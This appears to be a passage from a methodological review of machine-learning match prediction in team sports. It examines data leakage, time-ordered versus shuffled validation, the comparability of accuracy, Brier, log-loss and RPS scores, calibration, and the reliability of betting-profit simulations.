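Rolling averages can put a test match's result among the training inputs. In Li and colleagues' baseball data, the Houston Astros' share of wins is 0.333 in the row used to predict their fourth game of 2015 and 0.5 in the next row, because they won that game. If a random split put the fourth game in the test set and the fifth in the training set, a person could work out who won the fourth by comparing the two rows. Most models can't do this, because they treat each row as a separate example.

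The similarity between neighbouring rows is a more serious problem. Two ten-match averages calculated one match apart have nine matches in common, so a set of such averages can identify one team at one point in the season. A flexible model can then use the results of matches just before and just after the one it is predicting.

In *Wellness Forecasting by External and Internal Workloads in Elite Soccer Players*, Rossi, Perri and colleagues (2022) predicted how 17 players at a Serie A club would feel the next day (high, moderate or low wellness), rather than match results. Their data covered 2,728 individual training sessions and matches from one season, and many of the inputs were averages over the previous 7 or 28 days. They tested two algorithms both with random tenfold cross-validation and in season order, retraining the models each week to predict the next week.

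| Model | Random cross-validation | Season order |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 74% | 63% |
| Decision tree | 67% | 56% |
| Guessing in proportion to the classes | 37% | 37% |

Both algorithms scored 11 points lower when tested in season order than in random cross-validation. In random cross-validation, there is about a 99% chance that the training set includes the player's session just before or just after the one being tested, and about an 81% chance that it includes both. Ten of XGBoost's 15 most important inputs in that test were 28-day averages, which barely change from one day to the next.

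Leakage probably doesn't account for all 11 points. Cross-validation always trains on 90% of the season, while the season-order models had very little data in the early weeks. XGBoost's accuracy in season order rose as the weeks passed and reached 87% in the final week, although one week is a small sample. To separate the effect of leakage from that of training-set size, the researchers would have needed a third test with randomly chosen training sets as small as those used in season order.

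*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) included such a test in a much larger comparison. Roth trained models on 2,047 public datasets from many fields, with and without various mistakes, and measured how each mistake changed the AUC. For match data, AUC would be the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen win higher than a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

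Roth studied time order in a separate group of datasets with dates. In 14 with genuine timestamps, random splits raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 after adjusting for the size of the training set. For a model that starts with an AUC of 0.70, that adds roughly two percentage points of accuracy. In 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should do little to predict future ones, the average change was −0.006.

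The average rise of 0.023 is a rough guide at best. Only eight of the 14 datasets showed any rise. A sample of credit-card fraud data showed a rise of 0.12, but the complete fraud dataset showed a rise of only 0.013. If the average includes the 0.12, using 0.013 instead would lower it to about 0.015. Sports data could show a larger or smaller effect, depending on how quickly teams change and how easily a model can recognise them.

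### Several rows from one match

Some datasets store each match twice, once from each team's point of view. A random 80:20 split then leaves about 80% of test rows with their twin in the training set. If a model could recognise every twin and reverse its result, and was right 60% of the time on the remaining rows, its accuracy would be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

Few models would come close to this worst case. A win for one team is a loss for the other, so a model that matches a row to its twin by date and stadium and predicts the same result will be wrong unless the match was a draw. A logistic regression that uses the differences between the teams gains little from the twin, because the second row contains the same information with the signs reversed. But readers can't assume the effect is harmless. Song and colleagues entered 59 World Cup matches twice and used tenfold cross-validation,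 so about nine in ten rows would have had their twin in the training set unless the researchers kept the pairs together.

Exact copies are more dangerous because they have the same result as well as the same inputs. Researchers can create them by merging files from different sources, which Bunker and colleagues say may be necessary to get all the desired inputs. If one file lists "Man United" and another "Manchester United", the software may keep both rows for the same match.

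Roth copied test rows into the training set at rates of 5%, 10% and 30%, and found that the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. Decision trees that can grow without limit gained the most at the two higher rates because they can memorise individual rows, while logistic regression gained much less. In the most extreme setting, the AUC rose by 0.073.

Ball-by-ball cricket data has far more rows per match. A Twenty20 match has up to 240 balls, not counting wides and no-balls. Suppose a researcher records the eventual winner on every row and randomly splits the rows 80:20 into training and test sets. In a full-length match, each test ball then has about 191 other balls from the same match in the training set. If the inputs include the date and the two teams, a decision tree can use them to match the test ball to those rows and output the recorded winner.

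The test set would also look much larger than it is. A dataset of 756 matches has about 180,000 balls but only 756 results to predict. Counting 36,000 of those balls as separate tests would give a margin of error of half a percentage point, which is too small. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping all the rows from a match on the same side of the split. A split by date does this automatically.

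Medical researchers have made the same mistake. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes studies of brain recordings in which samples from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. The models could learn to recognise that person instead of a pattern that applied to other people, which inflated their scores.

### An 88% result in cricket

The most extreme form of overlap is testing a model on the same matches it learned from. This may explain a result in *Prediction of IPL Match Outcome Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Srikantaiah, Khetan and colleagues, 2021), which studied the Indian Premier League, a Twenty20 cricket competition. The paper reported 88.1% accuracy for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. But in tenfold cross-validation, which tests a model on matches left out of its training, the same algorithm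 averaged 50%, with a range of 43% to 58% across the ten parts.

They don't explain the difference. They say they set aside 30% of their 756 matches for testing, or about 227, and luck couldn't plausibly raise a model from 50% to 88% on that many matches. The scores for three of the other four algorithms correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 227. The random forest's 88.10% doesn't, since 200 out of 227 would round to 88.11%, but it does match 666 out of 756, so the model may have been scored on the whole dataset, including the matches it was trained on.

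A difference of 0.01 points is weak evidence by itself, but together with the cross-validation results it suggests that the researchers scored the random forest on the whole dataset, including the matches it had trained on. The 50% is a much better estimate of how well it would predict new matches, even though it comes from cross-validation. The researchers list the teams, venue, city and toss among the factors that matter most, and if these were the model's inputs, shuffling the matches would have done little to inflate that estimate.

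### Preparing the data before splitting it

Researchers usually process the data before training, and some do it before separating the test set. One common step is scaling, which subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation to put inputs such as shots and possession on a similar scale. If the calculation includes the test matches, the average number of shots might change from 13.1 to 13.2. This is technically leakage, but it reveals almost nothing about who won any match.

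Other steps in preparing the data use match results. Researchers may keep only the inputs most closely related to winning. If they include the test matches in that calculation, they will keep some inputs only because those inputs happened to fit the test matches. Researchers may also replace each team's name with its share of wins, a method called target encoding. If they calculate that share from the whole dataset, it includes the results of the match being predicted and every later one.

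Bunker and colleagues note that CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, processes rows in sequence when calculating such averages, so that a row's own result doesn't leak into its inputs. But the sequence is random by default, so an average can still include later matches.

Oversampling can do the most damage. Draws are less common than home wins, and some researchers add copies of them so that the model pays them more attention. Suppose a season has 170 home wins, 110 away wins and 100 draws. To make the three groups equal, a researcher copies 60 of the away wins and 70 of the draws, for a total of 510 rows. Now 260 of these rows, or 51%, have an identical copy somewhere in the data. After a random 80:20 split, about 41% of test rows have their copy in the training set. A model that memorises its training rows and is right half the time on the others would score

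0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.70.

A model with an ordinary accuracy of 50% would appear to have 70%. Its apparent accuracy would rise most on draws. The researcher could have avoided this by splitting the matches first and copying only those in the training set.

Some researchers use SMOTE, which creates new rows by blending similar existing ones instead of copying them. Roth found that it inflated scores as much as copying did. The table gives the average effect of several mistakes that Roth compared.

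| Mistake | Datasets | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling before the split | 2,047 | 0.000 |
| Selecting inputs before the split, with few inputs per row | 72 | 0.001 |
| Selecting inputs before the split, with more than one input per ten rows | 49 | 0.018 |
| Target encoding before the split | 1,208 | 0.021 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | 2,047 | 0.040 |
| Oversampling before the split, 2,000 rows | 206 | 0.069 |
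| Oversampling before the split, 500 rows | 206 | 0.109 |

Scaling, the mistake that textbooks warn about most, had no measurable effect. Oversampling and choosing a model by its test score had much larger effects. The effect of oversampling was greater in small datasets, and a Premier League season has only 380 matches. Selecting inputs became a problem when there were many inputs and few rows, as there would be in a study using 30 statistics from a 64-match World Cup.

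These averages come from many kinds of data, most of it unrelated to time, so they are better for ranking the mistakes than for correcting a particular paper's accuracy. Roth also warns that the comparison tested the effect of ignoring groups, such as several rows from one match, on only one dataset, which recorded clicks on advertisements. Ignoring groups raised the AUC by 0.01 there, but the effect could be much larger in ball-by-ball data.

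### Soccer results near 100%

Most studies that predict whether a soccer match will end in a win, draw or loss report an accuracy of 45% to 55%. Bunker and colleagues suggest that an accuracy above 80% or 90% may be a sign that the researchers shuffled the matches. Their example is a decision tree that scored 99.56% in tenfold cross-validation in *A comparative study of data mining techniques on football match prediction* (Rosli et al., 2018).

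Shuffling is unlikely to be the main reason for that figure. It can help a model learn how strong the teams were, but strong teams still lose and draw. A model needs information about the match itself to get nearly every result right. That information could come from copies of the test matches or from post-match inputs such as goals.

The number of errors fits the second explanation. Three Premier League seasons have 1,140 matches, and five errors in that many would give an accuracy of 99.56%. A decision tree checks one number at a time, so it can't directly test whether the home team scored more goals than the visitors. It can learn the result that goes with each common score, such as 2–1 or 0–0, but it may get a few unusual scores wrong. Five errors in three seasons would be about right for a tree that had both teams' goals among its inputs. But this is an inference from one percentage,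 and a list of the inputs would be much stronger evidence.

A related study makes it more plausible that the 99.56% paper used post-match inputs. *Bayesian Approach to Classification of Football Match Outcome* (Abdul Rahman, Mustapha and colleagues, 2018) reported an average accuracy of 90.0% for three Premier League seasons. Two of its four researchers also worked on the 99.56% paper. They downloaded the 2018 study's data from a website whose files contain match statistics alongside the results. A model given such a file unedited receives post-match information.

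Testing on new matches can help distinguish the two faults. If a model scored well only because of shuffling or copied rows, its accuracy should fall on matches from a later season. If its inputs contain the result, its accuracy will stay high, because the new rows contain their results too. *Match outcomes prediction of six top English Premier League clubs* reports 100% accuracy both in fivefold cross-validation and on separate, new data. This is better evidence that the inputs revealed the results than it is for the paper's conclusion that its choice of inputs and method could produce reliable predictions. The model was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted inputs, so it could subtract one team's goals from the other's and make no errors.

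### When is shuffling harmless?

Not all statisticians agree that data with a time order rules out ordinary cross-validation. Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo argued in 2018 that it can be valid for autoregressive models, which predict the next value in a series from the values just before it. Such a model has the form

next value = g(previous values) + error,

where g is the pattern the model has to learn. If g captures everything useful about the past, the errors are pure luck, and the error at one time is unrelated to the errors at any other. A model that trains on later rows then learns more about g, which is the purpose of training, but nothing about the luck in the test row. Shuffling also lets researchers test on every row instead of only the last part of the series, which makes the estimate of accuracy less noisy.

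The argument applies only if no pattern remains in the errors, but in match data one often does. Suppose a model underrates a promoted club by ten percentage points in every match of the season. If the inputs include the club's name and the season, a random forest can learn the correction from spring matches and apply it to matches from the previous autumn. A logistic regression that uses only the difference between two ratings can't, because its input doesn't identify the club.

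The pattern also has to stay the same over time. Home advantage in the Premier League, for example, largely disappeared without crowds in 2020–21. With tenfold cross-validation, about 90% of that season's matches would be in the training set. A model that knew the season or the attendance could learn that playing at home no longer helped and use this to predict the opening weekend, before any forecaster could have measured the change. The argument also fails if a match is stored twice, because both copies have the same result, including the part due to chance.

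Match data come closest to meeting the conditions for a shuffled test when each match has one row, the researcher has calculated every rating from earlier matches only, and the model is too simple to identify a team in a particular season. To check for a remaining pattern in the errors, researchers can subtract the forecast probability of a win from the result (1 for a win, 0 otherwise) and average the difference for each team in each half of a season. If teams that did better than forecast in the first half tend to do so again in the second, the errors aren't purely random and a shuffled test could overstate the model's accuracy.

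Even when this check finds no pattern in the errors, cross-validation has little advantage for a researcher with many seasons of data. Walk-forward evaluation, which predicts each round from earlier ones, can test on thousands of matches without requiring the errors to be unrelated. Researchers are most tempted to shuffle matches when they have only one season or tournament, but with so few matches it is hard to tell whether any pattern remains in the errors.

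## Can results reported in different measures be compared?

Two studies can avoid every fault described so far and still report figures that can't be compared, because they count different matches or score their forecasts differently.

### Which matches count?

Huang and Chang report accuracies for the 2006 soccer World Cup of 62.5% with draws and 76.9% without. These percentages could represent 40 correct predictions out of 64 matches with draws and 52 without, but more likely represent 10 out of 16 and 13. *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks for Classification and Prediction* (Chang, 2007) reports the same percentages and lists predictions only for the knockout rounds, which had 16 matches. The network learned from earlier rounds, so it couldn't predict the group stage. With 16 matches instead of 64, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% accuracy widens to 39–82%.

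Huang and Chen (2011), in *Multilayer Perceptron for Prediction of 2006 World Cup Football Game*, describe a similar network in more detail. It estimated each team's chance of winning and picked the team with the higher estimate, so it could almost never predict a draw. Huang and Chen left out four matches that went to penalties and reported 75% accuracy, or 9 of the other 12. If those four draws count as errors, the accuracy is 56%. If the shoot-out winner counts as the match winner, the accuracy would be between 56% and 81%, depending on how many of the four the network got right. Chang's thesis covers the same tournament, but its total of 13 matches implies that it left out only three draws.

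The effect of leaving out draws is easy to calculate for a model that never predicts one. If a share d of matches are draws, then

accuracy without draws = accuracy with draws / (1 − d).

If 25% of matches are draws, removing them raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 67%, although its predictions are the same. Danisik and colleagues' two figures, 52.5% and 70.2%, fit this formula if 25% of their matches were draws. One-third of the matches in Odachowski and Grekow's sample were draws, so their accuracy of 46% would rise to 69% by the formula. Bunker and Susnjak report that Odachowski and Grekow got about 70% when they ignored draws. Almost all of the improvement could therefore have come from removing matches that the model was bound to get wrong.

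The baseline also depends on how draws are treated. Suppose home teams win 45% of a league's matches, away teams win 30%, and 25% are draws. Always picking the home team is right in 45% of all matches, or 60% if draws are excluded. If draws are merged with away wins, the model predicts only whether the home team will win, and always answering "no" is right 55% of the time. A model with 58% accuracy would be excellent on the first task, below the baseline on the second, and slightly above it on the third.

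Predicting who will win if the match isn't drawn is a reasonable task. Some bookmakers offer this bet and refund the stake after a draw. If a forecast gives 50% for a home win, 30% for a draw and 20% for an away win, the home team's chance of winning if the match isn't drawn is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20), or 71%. But a researcher should compare such a forecast only with others that also exclude draws.

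### One forecast, several scores

Accuracy reduces the forecast just described to a pick of the home team. Three other common measures use the forecast's probabilities, and a lower score is better on all three.

The Brier score compares each probability with 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the others, then adds the squared differences. If the match is drawn, the score is

(0.50 − 0)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² = 0.78.

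Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. For a draw it is −ln(0.30), or 1.20.

The ranked probability score (RPS) treats the results as ordered, with the draw in the middle. It breaks the forecast into two yes-or-no questions: will the home team win (50%), and will it avoid defeat (80%)? It then averages the squared errors. After a draw, the answers are no and yes, so the score is

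[(0.50 − 0)² + (0.80 − 1)²] / 2 = 0.145.

| Result | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.145 |
| Draw | 0 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.145 |
| Away win | 0 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 0.445 |

Researchers average these scores over all the matches in the test set. For reference, someone who gave each result a one-third chance would always have a Brier score of 0.67 and a log loss of 1.10.

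The Brier score, log loss and RPS are all proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by stating the true probabilities. Suppose the true chances of a home win, draw and away win are 50%, 30% and 20%. Over many such matches, a forecaster who states these probabilities will average a Brier score of 0.62, a log loss of 1.03 and an RPS of 0.205. One who exaggerates and says 80%, 10% and 10% will average 0.76, 1.26 and 0.255. Both will have 50% accuracy, because both always pick the home team.

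Even scores with the same name may be on different scales. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of possible results, which turns 0.78 into 0.26 when there are three. For matches with two possible results, many papers use the squared error for only one of them, which halves the score. Log loss also depends on the base of the logarithm. A 50% forecast that comes true scores 0.69 with the natural logarithm and 1.00 with base 2.

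A paper may switch scales without saying so. Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, reports Brier scores of 0.586 to 0.638 for three models tested on Premier League matches. Later, the paper gives an average Brier error of 0.242 for the early seasons and 0.234 for the late ones. Averaging over the three possible match results instead of summing doesn't explain the difference, because dividing the first scores by three gives 0.195 to 0.213.

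### Measures for uneven classes and winning margins

Balanced accuracy, which Pathak and Wadhwa used for cricket, also works with three possible results. Suppose a soccer season has 170 home wins, 110 away wins and 100 draws, and a model correctly predicts 130, 65 and 5 of them. Its ordinary accuracy is 200 / 380, or 53%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on home wins (76%), away wins (59%) and draws (5%), which is 47%. Balanced accuracy is lower because it counts draws as much as home wins, and the model is very bad at predicting draws. Both figures are correct, so a reader who compared one paper's 53% with another's 47% could be comparing identical models.

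Some models predict the winning margin instead of the winner. Researchers usually score these by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error per match. If a model's margins are wrong by 3, 4 and 12 points in three basketball games, its RMSE is √(169 / 3), or 7.5 points.

A model with a lower RMSE doesn't necessarily predict more winners correctly. If the home team wins by one point, predicting that it would lose by one gives an error of only two points but the wrong winner, while predicting that it would win by 15 gives the right winner but an error of 14 points.

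To turn a predicted margin into a win probability, a researcher needs to know how much the prediction errors vary. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, a predicted five-point home win corresponds to about a 66% chance of winning. Researchers can also train one model on margins and another on winners, then compare how many winners each predicts correctly. Bunker and Susnjak report mixed results from such comparisons. Predicting the winner directly worked better for Delen and colleagues and for Soto-Valero, while predicting the margin worked better for Danisik and colleagues.

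### Is a draw closer to a home win?

The forecast in the table gave a home win a 50% chance and a draw only 30%, yet its RPS is the same after either result. This is because the two results differ only in the answer to the first question, whether the home team won, and a 50% forecast is equally wrong either way.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should reflect the order of the results. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, attributes the popularity of RPS in soccer largely to a 2012 paper by Constantinou and Fenton, who argued that it should. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal to draw and two to win, so a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is.

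Constantinou and Fenton made up five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and explained which forecast they considered better. Of the scores they compared, only RPS was better for their preferred forecast every time. The home team wins the fourth match, and both forecasts give that result a 60% chance. One gives the draw 25% and the away win 15%, and the other reverses those numbers. Their Brier scores and log losses are identical, but the first has the better RPS (0.091 against 0.111) because it put more of the remaining probability on the draw.

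The fifth match, another home win, is more controversial.

| Forecast | Home | Draw | Away | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.097 |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.100 |

The second forecast gave the actual result a higher probability, but its RPS is slightly worse. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first forecast because it was more confident that the away team wouldn't win. They pointed out that the first forecast would also have been more useful to someone betting against an away win.

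Wheatcroft's main objection is that one result can't show which forecast was better. In Constantinou and Fenton's first match, one forecast gives the home team a 100% chance and the other gives it 90%, with 10% for the draw. The home team wins, so Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first forecast. But if the true chance was 90%, the second was exactly right, and the first would eventually fail badly in a series of such matches. Wheatcroft also notes that a small change to the first forecast in the fifth match, to 30% for the draw and 13% for the away win, would have given the second the better RPS. For the bettor, Wheatcroft suggests scoring the forecast of "away win or not" separately.

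Wheatcroft argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to what actually happened, because a home win reveals little about how likely the draw was. Log loss is the only proper scoring rule with this property. It is also easier to interpret, because if one model's average log loss is 0.02 lower than another's, it gave the actual results about 2% more probability on average (e^0.02 is about 1.02).

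Wheatcroft then tested how many matches each score needed to identify a perfect forecaster. The first experiment used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, a coin flip decided which forecast in a pair gave the true probabilities, and the computer drew a result from them. The perfect forecaster stated those probabilities, and the imperfect one stated the other forecast. Wheatcroft counted how often each score rated the perfect forecaster as better after a given number of matches.

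Log loss was the best overall at identifying which forecaster knew the true probabilities. It beat the Brier score and RPS for almost every number of matches with the fifth pair, and had a slight advantage with the second. With the fourth pair, log loss and the Brier score performed about equally well, and both were clearly better than RPS over many matches, even though only RPS could separate that pair's two forecasts after a home win.

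In a second, more realistic experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English soccer matches into probabilities, then treated one match's probabilities as the truth and a similar match's as the imperfect forecast. Matches counted as similar if their three probabilities differed on average by less than a set amount, which ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points. Log loss identified the perfect forecaster significantly more often than the Brier score or RPS did. The Brier score beat RPS when the forecasts were very similar, but the two generally didn't differ significantly when the forecasts were further apart.

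These results are a good argument against using RPS alone, especially to compare nearly equal models. But in both experiments one forecaster knew the true probabilities, which never happens with real matches. Two imperfect models can rank differently on different proper scores, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of error matter more. A practical drawback of log loss is that a single result to which a model gave zero probability makes its average infinite, however good its other forecasts were.

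### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal forecasts

Probabilities are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. *Using Conformal Win Probability to Predict the Winners* (2022), a study of college basketball, checks this by grouping games with similar forecasts, as Lopez and colleagues did with betting odds. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and actual win rates across these groups, with larger groups counting for more.

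Suppose three models pick the same winners in 100 matches without draws, and 60 of the picks are right. Model A gives every pick a 60% chance of winning, and Model B gives every pick a 90% chance. Model C gives half of its picks 70% and the other half 50%, and the picks in each half win at exactly those rates. All three models have 60% accuracy, but their Brier scores, using one squared error per match, are 0.24, 0.33 and 0.23.

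Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.50 on every pick. Betting 1 unit on each of the 100 picks would return 60 × 1.50, or 90 units, a loss of 10%. Someone who trusted model A would expect that loss and decline to bet. Someone who trusted model B would expect a return of 0.90 × 1.50, or 1.35 for every 1 staked, and would bet on all of them. Someone who trusted model C would bet only on the picks with a 70% chance, and make a profit of 5%.

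Models A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C is more useful because it separates stronger picks from weaker ones. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a model has any skill. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) found that a forecast which always gave the home team the average home win rate from the previous ten years was well calibrated, although it didn't depend on which teams were playing. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they depend on both calibration and the ability to separate likely winners from unlikely ones.

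Researchers can often improve calibration after training by adjusting the probabilities. If a model's 90% picks win only 60% of the time, they can replace 90% with 60%. But this won't help if the forecasts are already well calibrated. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) fitted such an adjustment to NBA prices from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a team wins, and tested it on a later season. The original prices did slightly better than the adjusted ones on all four measures, including the Brier score and log loss.

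### Choosing a model for betting

In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2024) tested whether bettors should choose a model by its accuracy or by its calibration. They trained models on several NBA seasons and simulated bets on a single season at published odds. Models chosen by calibration returned +34.69% on average and +36.93% at best, while those chosen by accuracy returned −35.17% on average and +5.56% at best.

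The direction of the result makes sense, since a bettor needs to know whether a team's chance is higher than the odds imply. The size of the returns is harder to accept. If a bookmaker's margin is about 5%, equal bets placed at random would lose about 5% of the money staked, so a loss of 35% suggests that a few large bets had a big effect. One season is also a small test. Walsh and Joshi later published a correction, *Corrigendum to "Machine learning for sports betting"* (2025), and anyone citing these returns should check them against it.

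Other papers can also describe the comparison misleadingly. Galekwa and colleagues report "69.86% higher average returns" for models chosen by calibration, but the two averages differ by 69.86 percentage points, not 69.86%. A return 69.86% higher than 10% is about 17%, and the phrase has no clear meaning when the baseline return is a loss.

Shams's Premier League study also concludes that calibration matters more than accuracy. It covered 2006 to 2021, training models on earlier seasons to predict the next.

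| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 52.83% | 0.586 | −2.01% |
| LightGBM | 51.79% | 0.609 | −1.10% |
| XGBoost | 51.07% | 0.638 | +0.29% |

The most accurate model also had the best Brier score but lost the most money, so replacing accuracy with a proper scoring rule wouldn't have identified the profitable model. The differences in return may be luck. The reported profits and percentages imply about 5,500 bets of $100 for each model. If every bet was at roughly even money, the margin of error would be 2.6 percentage points, and it would be larger at longer odds, so all three returns are compatible with breaking even.

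The paper's evidence on bet sizes is more convincing. Many bettors use the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of their money to stake:

share = p − (1 − p) / (odds − 1),

where p is their estimate of the chance of winning. Shams measured a calibration error of 0.11, and illustrates it with teams that had a stated 60% chance but won only 49% of the time. At odds of 2.00, someone who believed the 60% would stake 0.60 − 0.40, or 20% of their money. If the true chance was 49%, they would typically lose about half of it within 30 bets. In Shams's simulation, a bettor who started with $10,000 and staked $100 each time finished with $11,611, while one who used the Kelly criterion finished with $9,206.

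### Is betting profit good evidence?

Profit measures something different from forecasting ability, because a profitable model has to be right when the bookmaker is wrong. Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, compared accuracy with betting results in American football and basketball, and found that the payout depended on which games a model got right. Correctly picking a heavy favourite earns very little. Hubacek (2024) shows that a model can make money even if it is worse than the market by the usual measures, as long as its errors differ from the market's. A model that forecasts better than other published models may still lose money.

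Simulated profits also depend on the odds data being correct. In a 2023 paper, Ramirez, Reade and Singleton used Wikipedia page views to look for mispriced odds on women's tennis matches. Their model measured how far each player's views on the day before a match exceeded her usual number. They fitted it to matches from 2016 to 2018 and simulated bets from January 2019 to February 2020. Two versions returned 17.3% and 28.8% at odds from Bet365, a large bookmaker. Earlier tennis studies had reported returns of about 4%.

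Clegg and Cartlidge (2023), in *Not feeling the buzz*, reproduced these results from the original data, then found that one bet accounted for all the profit. The data listed odds of 5.50 on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi in March 2019. The best odds from dozens of bookmakers were 2.10, and the average was 1.85, so the 5.50 was almost certainly an error. The stake under the Kelly criterion was 39% of the betting budget, and Hercog won. Without that bet, the returns were −7.4% and −6.3%.

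The size of the stake implies that the model gave Hercog about a 50% chance of winning. The same formula would have staked about 5% of the budget at odds of 2.10 and nothing at 1.85. The model's forecast was unremarkable, and correcting the odds would barely have changed an accuracy or Brier score calculated from it.

One strategy remained profitable after the correction. It bet only on matches in which the average odds gave each player roughly a 40% to 60% chance of winning, and its return fell from 29.4% to 12.4% over 262 bets. Clegg and Cartlidge calculated that random betting would do as well only 0.2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks because the strategy was the most successful of several. When they extended the test to August 2023, the strategy made no further profit after February 2020. The market may have become more efficient, or the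 earlier profit may have been partly luck.

Few betting simulations contain enough bets to show whether the return differs from zero. For equal bets at even money, the margin of error on the return is about 1.96 / √n, or 12 percentage points for 262 bets. Distinguishing a 4% return from zero would take about 2,400 bets. Longer odds and unequal stakes increase that number because a few bets then account for most of the profit.

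A simulation may also use odds that a bettor couldn't have obtained. Some studies take the best price from dozens of bookmakers just before each match, which Ramirez and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Clegg and Cartlidge add that a strategy can then profit from a bookmaker whose odds are out of line with the average, without forecasting anything about the match.

Even a percentage profit depends on which amount researchers divide the profit by. One version of the Wikipedia strategy originally made a profit of 124% of the budget for a single bet. It staked 7.15 times that budget in total over 312 bets, so its return on the money staked was 17.3%. A reader who compared the 124% with another paper's return on stakes would think the strategy was about seven times as profitable as it was.

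### When is accuracy good enough?

Bunker and Susnjak defend accuracy as a suitable measure for team sports, partly because readers need no training to understand it. Its best-known weakness is that a model can score well by always predicting a very common result, but they argue that home and away wins are usually fairly balanced over a season. This argument is sound for a basketball league, where always picking the home team cannot give an accuracy far above 60%.

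Accuracy discards information even when the classes are balanced. If one model gives the home team a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, the forecasts are nearly identical, but one counts as right and the other as wrong. Accuracy is adequate for a claim about picking winners, but not for one about probabilities or betting. In the 2017 soccer forecasting competition, some of the models ranked differently on accuracy than on the ranked probability score (RPS).

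No formula can convert a published accuracy into any of the other scores. The three models with 60% accuracy in the earlier example had Brier scores from 0.23 to 0.33, and other models with the same accuracy could fall outside that range. Comparing results reported in different measures requires each model's probabilities for every match, from which anyone can calculate the same measures for all the models.

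## How common are these faults, and do reviews catch them?

The studies discussed so far only illustrate particular faults. Measuring how often those faults occur requires collecting studies systematically and checking each one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deployability of machine-learning prediction models in elite and high-level team sports* for papers published between 2016 and 2026. They searched eight databases, screened 7,870 records and kept 80 papers, more than half of them on soccer.

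### Rating 87 prediction tasks

Guan and colleagues rated tasks rather than papers, because one paper can make more than one kind of prediction. They counted two tasks if a soccer paper predicted both the result and the exact score, but only one if a paper tested several algorithms on the same task. Of the 87 tasks, 25 were forecasts made before a match, 11 were predictions during a match, and 15 concerned athletes' condition, such as fatigue or wellness. Four more were related tasks, such as forecasting a player's training load. Another 23 used information that would not have existed when the prediction was needed, and nine were on side topics such as long-term talent.

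For each task, Guan and Jin independently checked when the prediction would be available and whether every input existed by then. They also checked whether test data had influenced the training and whether the test resembled the model's intended use. Finally, they checked whether the study's researchers had examined calibration or, for numerical predictions, systematic error, and whether the paper made clear who could use the model and under what conditions. A third researcher, Mao, settled disagreements.

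The table gives the ratings for the first five checks. The sixth used different categories, and calibration didn't apply to one task.

| Check | Sufficient | Some concerns | High concerns | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the prediction | 57 | 3 | 27 | – |
| Availability of inputs | 55 | 2 | 30 | – |
| Leakage control | 7 | 31 | 49 | – |
| Validation | 21 | 41 | 25 | – |
| Calibration or similar | 6 | 16 | – | 64 |

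"Leakage control" has a narrower meaning here than data leakage does elsewhere in this report. It covers mistakes such as oversampling before the data is split or putting two rows from one match on opposite sides of the split. Post-match inputs are counted under availability instead. Only seven tasks (8%) had sufficient leakage control. One of the seven concerned athletes' condition, so at most six of the 25 pre-game forecasts had sufficient control.

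A poor rating doesn't mean that a model's score was wrong. If a paper didn't describe a step, Guan and colleagues could record the uncertainty but couldn't tell whether the researchers had done the step properly. Some of the mistakes are also nearly harmless, as Roth found for scaling the data before splitting it.

Guan and colleagues also assessed 78 of the tasks, all except the side topics, with PROBAST, a standard tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has four parts, covering the participants, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, and a high risk of bias in any one of them makes the overall risk high. They rated the overall risk high in 56 tasks, unclear in 21 and low in one. The analysis was almost always the reason. They rated it low-risk in only one task, compared with 65 for the choice of participants and 72 for the definition of the outcome.

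The only task with a low risk of bias was among the 23 with unavailable inputs. This was possible because Guan and colleagues judged risk of bias against each study's own aim, and a study that sets out to explain finished matches can do so soundly. None of the 55 main tasks, which include all the pre-game forecasts, had a low risk of bias.

Their overall scale runs from "non-deployable" through "limited" and "moderate" to "moderate-to-strong". Of the 25 pre-game forecasts, 14 were rated at least moderate, and four of these got the top rating. Two of the four were soccer models whose predictions were fixed before anyone knew the test results. A third, for Australian football, kept both teams' rows from a match together and used a later season as its test. The 11 limited forecasts included a soccer model based on bookmakers' odds. Its developers used the same 153 test matches to choose one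 of the model's settings and then to study which risky predictions to filter out.

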